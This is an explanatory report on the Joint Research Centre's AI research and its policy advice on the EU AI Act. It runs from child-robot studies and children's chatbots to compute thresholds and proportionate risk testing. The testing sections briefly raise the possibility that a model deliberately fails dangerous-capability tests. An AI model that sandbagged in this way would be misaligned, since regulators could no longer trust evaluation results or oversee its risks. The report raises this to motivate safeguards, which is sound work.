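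Their partner was Haru, a tabletop robot from the Honda Research Institute. It did not speak, but showed the best next move by lighting up in the colours of the disk and the peg. The children knew that a hidden researcher operated it. The robot took turns with ten of the children, suggesting a move after each of theirs. The other ten worked alone and could ask for help by speaking or pressing a button. Each child was scheduled for four sessions within a week: one without the robot, two with it, and a final one without it.

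The children who could choose when to ask for help did better in the final session, although they varied greatly in how often they asked. This fits the researchers' expectation that control over the robot leaves more room to explore. But six of the ten children in that group had not completed the first session, and one did not complete the last. Most of the group therefore had no baseline, and they may have been better at the puzzle from the beginning. The study measured children's performance directly, but it provides only weak evidence that the robot's style of help caused the difference. Charisi and colleagues designed it mainly to observe closely how each child's strategy developed, and small samples are normal in that kind of study.

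Bennetot, Charisi and Díaz-Rodríguez later gave the puzzle to a simple learning algorithm in *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (2020). They found that it benefited from expert help as children do, whether or not it had asked for the help. *The effects of robot cognitive reliability and social positioning on child-robot team* (2021) replaced the hidden operator with an autonomous Haru and studied pairs of children aged 5 to 8 instead of single children, to see how the robot's behaviour affects the relationship between the two children.

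### Children's rights and children's chatbots

*Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (Charisi, Chaudron and colleagues, 2022) reviews international policies and research on recommender systems, conversational agents and robots. It also draws on two workshops with young people and three with researchers and policymakers. The authors came from three JRC units, so the report is only partly HUMAINT's.

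The report's most unusual proposal is "AI minimisation", under which governments and companies would treat AI for children as a limited resource and use it only where it serves a valuable purpose. The report's other requirements are in line with the expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They include respect for children's agency, their capacity to act and choose for themselves.

The report recommends assessing systems before and during use, bringing researchers, companies and policymakers together, and involving children in design. It also asks policymakers to weigh rights against each other when they conflict. An age check, for example, may protect a young child from harmful content but require every user to hand over personal data. *Examining artificial intelligence technologies through the lens of children's rights* (2022), a Joint Research Centre news article about the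 report, describes the main recommendation as involving children and their caregivers in new AI policies and initiatives.

The workshops suggest why that involvement matters. Children and policymakers stressed AI in education, while researchers stressed its effects on thinking, behaviour and development. Transparency mattered to both researchers and children, but policymakers ranked it last. According to the Joint Research Centre, the young panel consisted of 18 people aged 14 to 20 from nine countries. Some may have been adults, and all were older than most of the children who solved puzzles with Haru. Their views are useful evidence of what concerned teenagers want, but not of how AI affects children. The report lists effects on children's cognition, development and play among the remaining gaps in research.

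Marina Escobar-Planas, one of its authors, worked on the narrower problem of chatbots and voice assistants. *Enhancing the Design of a Conversational Agent for an Ethical Interaction* (Escobar-Planas, Gómez and Martínez-Hinarejos, 2022) points out that companies design these mainly for adults with typical speech, and that they work less well for children. Children differ from adults in behaviour and needs as well as voice, so better speech recognition would solve only part of the problem.

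Her guidelines for developers started from a literature review of the opportunities and risks. She and her colleagues then adapted general ethical guidelines for AI to children's conversational agents through a Delphi process, in which experts from several disciplines give their judgements in successive rounds. *From Ethical Guidelines to Practical Guidance to Develop Trustworthy Conversational Agents*, by the same three researchers, summarises the result. Escobar-Planas also wrote her doctoral thesis on the subject, *Trustworthy Conversational Agents for Children* (2024), with Gómez as one of two supervisors. A Delphi process can establish what experts agree on, which is a sensible basis for design advice, but finding out whether a chatbot that follows the advice is better for a six-year-old requires trials with children.

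## Advice on the AI Act: definitions, risk classes and general-purpose models

HUMAINT's advice on the AI Act, like its guidance on children's chatbots, relies more on expert analysis than on experiments. In a timeline of EU policy on AI, the Joint Research Centre (JRC) claims "an instrumental role in informing the terminology and risk classification within the Act". The claim is about the JRC as a whole, and HUMAINT is only one of its teams.

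Before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, researchers could supply evidence for the proposal. From then until the political agreement of December 2023, they could advise the people negotiating the text. Since the agreement, they have mainly developed methods for applying the Act. Public evidence of the JRC's role is weakest for the first period and strongest for the last.

### Before the proposal

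In their editors' note to *Training Compute Thresholds* by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), Gómez and her JRC colleague David Fernández Llorca write that the JRC has supported the legislative process since 2020. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 publication that Gómez co-wrote, offers a taxonomy of AI and a list of keywords for the main areas of research. Such a list is useful for counting AI papers or companies, but it is not enough to decide whether a law covers a particular program.

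In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", and the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act used the same phrase. Risk classes also predated the proposal. Germany's Data Ethics Commission recommended five levels in 2019, from no special rules up to a ban, and the European Commission discussed that scheme in its White Paper on AI in February 2020.

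The JRC may still have helped to refine the definition or choose the high-risk uses. Convincing proof would be an early draft, a citation in the proposal's impact assessment, or testimony from someone who wrote the text. The JRC's timeline includes none of these.

The Joint Research Centre's *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026) gives a later account that is easier to believe, although it too comes from the organisation whose influence is in question. It dates the JRC's help with defining "AI system", "general-purpose AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" to 2021–2023, during the negotiations. The 2021 proposal did not define the last three terms, so the negotiators had to work them out.

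### Four terms for AI

Fernández Llorca, Gómez and colleagues compared how the Commission, the Council and Parliament each used the four terms before the final agreement. One co-author, Gabriele Mazzini, had led the drafting of the Commission's proposal, so the paper is good evidence that Gómez and the drafters worked closely together, but not of who influenced whom. It was published after the agreement, although the JRC could have shared the analysis earlier.

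The terms cover different things:

- An AI system is a whole working product, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters.
- A general-purpose AI system is a product that people can use for many purposes, including some that its maker did not plan.
- A foundation model is a component, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks.
- Generative AI produces content, such as text or images.

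The difference between a system and a model affects which companies have which legal duties. Suppose one company trains a language model and another builds a hiring tool with it. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the second company has duties. If the law covered only systems with a listed use, the first company would have no duties, and the second would have to answer for a component it could not inspect.

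Fernandez Llorca and colleagues concluded that the best way to define a foundation model is by its general-purpose capabilities, assessed with standardised methods. The final Act replaces "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", defined as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. This agrees with the paper's focus on general-purpose capabilities, but the Act gives no standard method for measuring generality, and the JRC later asked outside experts to propose one.

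The paper argues that lawmakers need no separate definition of generative AI if the definition of an AI system lists "content" among its outputs. It adds that some generative AI, such as a small program trained only to compose melodies, does not use a foundation model. The Commission's proposal listed "content" as an output, Parliament's version left it out, and the final Act includes it, so the negotiators may simply have gone back to the Commission's wording.

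The JRC continued its work on vocabulary throughout these years and published a *Glossary of human-centric artificial intelligence* (Estévez Almenzar, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, 2022) during the negotiations. The Act does not define "AI model" as a separate term. An internal JRC study in 2024 proposed defining it as "an operative abstraction of a parcel of the world", which would be hard to apply in court.

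### Sorting uses of facial processing

In 2022 JRC researchers, including Gómez, applied the proposed risk classes to software that analyses or alters images of faces. The study shows how the classes work on real products. It cannot be evidence that the JRC created them, because the Commission had published them a year earlier.

The researchers searched ten years of scientific papers and the product lists of 183 companies. Only 211 of the 37,194 papers described a specific application with some experiment or deployment. The researchers selected 60 applications: 20 that identify people, 7 that sort them by attributes such as age, 18 that recognise emotions, and 15 others. They then assigned each to a risk class based on their own reading of the proposal as it stood in June 2022.

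| Use | Class under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Police identify passers-by in real time | Banned, with exceptions such as a search for a missing child |
| Police identify people in recorded footage | High risk |
| A school records attendance | Minimal risk, or high risk if it penalises absent students |
| A car detects a drowsy driver | High risk if the car's safety depends on it |
| A shop gauges customers' satisfaction from their faces | Duty to inform people |
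| An artwork responds to visitors' emotions | Minimal risk |

The same software can fall into several risk classes, and it is hardest to classify when the class depends on what the buyer does with the result. For example, a company selling an attendance system may not know whether a school will use the records to punish anyone. Several uses of emotion recognition are also hard to classify, because they are high-risk only when the system is a safety component of a car or part of a medical device.

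The study placed most emotion recognition in the class that only requires transparency. The final Act instead bans it at work and in education, except for medical and safety uses, and treats most other emotion recognition as high-risk.

The study also identified a practical problem with the proposal's requirement that training data be free of errors. Even after automatic cleaning, one dataset of 42 million face images had a labelling error rate of just under 10%, or as many as 4.2 million wrong labels. The final Act requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". Technical advice may have prompted this change, but companies had made the same objection.

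Other JRC work from this period covered how companies could meet the Act's requirements. Gómez's team designed "use case cards", a template for recording a system's intended purpose and users, which largely determine its risk class. The JRC also lists a paper on explainable AI, meaning methods that show why a system produced its output. The paper treats these methods as an aid to transparency and human oversight, since the Act does not strictly require them. Another paper, on the burden of proof when AI causes damage, contributed to the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025. JRC researchers also analysed the plan for the Act's technical standards. This may be the most useful work for companies, because the standards are still unfinished.

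### Counting the operations behind a model

After the political agreement, the JRC turned to general-purpose models. Between September 2024 and June 2025 it coordinated 15 outside experts, working closely with the AI Office. The six resulting reports, which the JRC announced in October 2025, cover compute, generality, modification, capabilities, safety benchmarks and reach. Gómez and Fernández Llorca edited the collection, but the conclusions are the experts' own.

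The report on compute concerns the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Erben and colleagues give a simple estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For every token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to adjust the parameters takes about four. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

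6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

which is above the threshold. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. If this one used 20 billion at a time, the result would be 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well below it.

A regulator can check the figure against the hardware used for training. A typical advanced chip in 2024 could perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, of which training in practice uses perhaps 40%. At this rate, 10,000 chips would need about 52 days to reach the figure. Erben and colleagues want companies to report both estimates, which differ on average by a factor of 1.4, and to use their geometric mean. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula came within about 6% of a more detailed calculation.

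Training compute is a weaker indicator of what a model can do than it used to be. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. They can also improve a model after the main training with little extra compute. In one case, extra training that used about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on school mathematics from 45% to 68%. Many models now also do much of their reasoning while answering a question, and training compute does not include that work. Another problem is whether to count the compute used to generate training data. Erben and colleagues would exclude it if other developers could reuse the data, although the Act's recitals list generating such data among the activities that count.

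They recommend raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, which would exclude the model in the example, so that the regulator can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which it has the capacity to examine properly. But they acknowledge that more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. The choice depends on whether the law is meant to cover the leading models of the day or every model above a fixed level of ability. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so the exact number matters less.

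### Other ways to classify a model

The remaining five reports examine what compute cannot show about a model. The one on generality starts from 14 cognitive abilities, drawn partly from HUMAINT's research on jobs (Tolan and colleagues, 2021), and reduces them to four broad areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model would count as general-purpose if it did well enough across these areas, but policymakers would have to set the pass mark.

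Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues ask when a modified model becomes a new one, with its own legal duties. One method compares what the two versions can do, and another compares their answers to individual questions. If each version gets 80 out of 100 equally difficult questions right, but not the same 80, only the second method shows a difference. Using a proxy, such as the amount of compute used for the modification, takes less work. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold because they regard that as a legal and political choice.

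To find the most capable models, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren combine scores from several benchmarks into one number and compare it with a reference model's score. Their example uses tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. The regulator would choose the reference model and would have to keep it up to date for the method to work, because the Act's definition refers to the most advanced models and GPT-4o stopped being one long ago. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the models, benchmarks and thresholds every six months, and propose safeguards against companies that make a model score badly on purpose.

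JRC researchers found other weaknesses in benchmarks when they reviewed about 110 studies of their shortcomings (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The expert report on safety benchmarks also distinguishes capability from danger. A model of average general ability might still help with a cyberattack, so the report recommends testing for specific harms as well.

A model can also pose a systemic risk because many people use it. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose considering a model's reach even if the model is not especially advanced. Reach is the number of people who interact directly with a model, according to CADE's summary of the report, *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A slight political bias, for example, matters far more in a model with a hundred million users than in one with a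 thousand. Weak advice added up in a similar way in the hiring experiment.

### From the reports to the guidelines

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which companies the Act's rules for general-purpose models cover. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they explain how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it (LexisNexis, 2025). The Joint Research Centre says that the experts' work informed the guidelines, but comparing the two gives mixed results.

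| Question | Outside experts | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Is a model general-purpose? | Test it in four cognitive areas | Check whether training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and whether it can generate language, images or video |
| Does modifying a model make a company its provider? | Measure the change in behaviour or use a proxy, with no threshold set | Usually only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute |
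| How should companies estimate compute? | Use both methods and average them | Use either method |
| Where should the systemic-risk threshold be? | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup>, as in the Act |

The Commission chose the simpler option each time. It did not adopt the cognitive tests, and for modifications it used the proxy that Pacchiardi and colleagues had described as a faster approximation that needs fewer resources. It could not have raised the systemic-risk threshold in guidelines, because that requires a separate legal act. Both methods of estimating compute were already well known, so their appearance in the guidelines does not prove that the Commission took them from Erben and colleagues. The experts could have influenced the text, because they gave their input during the consultation, months before the reports came out. The evidence of influence is still better than for the 2021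 proposal, because the group is named, the dates are known and readers can compare the recommendations with the guidelines.

### How much testing is enough

Providers of the most advanced models must test them for systemic risks, and EU law requires the Commission's demands to be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, turn this legal principle into three steps:

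1. Suitability: the test must give useful information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
2. Necessity: no other test may give at least as much information for less burden. Burden includes money, time and intrusion into the company's business.
3. Balancing: the burden must not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

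One example is the risk that a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is a quick test that gives the model key information, including the section of code that contains the flaw. CyberGym is more realistic and covers many more flaws, but takes more work. With invented figures of 5 working days for the first and 30 for the second, both tests are suitable and necessary, because the shorter one cannot provide as much information as the longer one. If another test provided the same information as CyberGym in 20 days, the regulator could no longer demand CyberGym.

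Balancing information against burden then favours starting with HonestCyberEval. A model that fails even when it has the relevant code is unlikely to succeed without it, so 30 more days of testing would add little. Success is only weak evidence of danger because the model had so much help, so the regulator could then ask for CyberGym. This order works only if models do not fail on purpose, so safeguards against that matter here too. Mougan and colleagues do not say how much information is enough or how to compare it with burden, and they list both as problems for research.

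*New paper in Science* (2026), from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes the paper as a joint effort by the AI Office and the JRC. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office and two, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, at the JRC. The other 11 come from outside, and the paper expresses personal views. The mix clearly helps, because it brings together staff who know what the AI Office will have to decide and outside researchers who know what the tests can measure.

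It also raises a concern about independence. The AI Office may one day have to defend its demands as proportionate, and its staff have helped to write the criteria that others could use to judge those demands. EU courts give regulators some discretion in complex technical matters, so a paper in *Science* could influence their rulings. The outside authors provide a partial check, but some have interests of their own. Vasilios Mavroudis helped to create HonestCyberEval, and Dan Lahav declares a stake in his employer, Irregular. The three steps come from established EU law, and these connections do not make the reasoning wrong. They are still a reason for researchers with no ties to the AI Office or the tests to work on the open questions.

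The Commission can also test models itself. The rules for this took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code and parameters, and the same access as the provider's employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

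If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether it has appointed the same experts to evaluate models before. These criteria don't include other ties to the Commission, such as having advised it on the Act through the JRC. Experts must declare their interests, and providers can object to an appointment.
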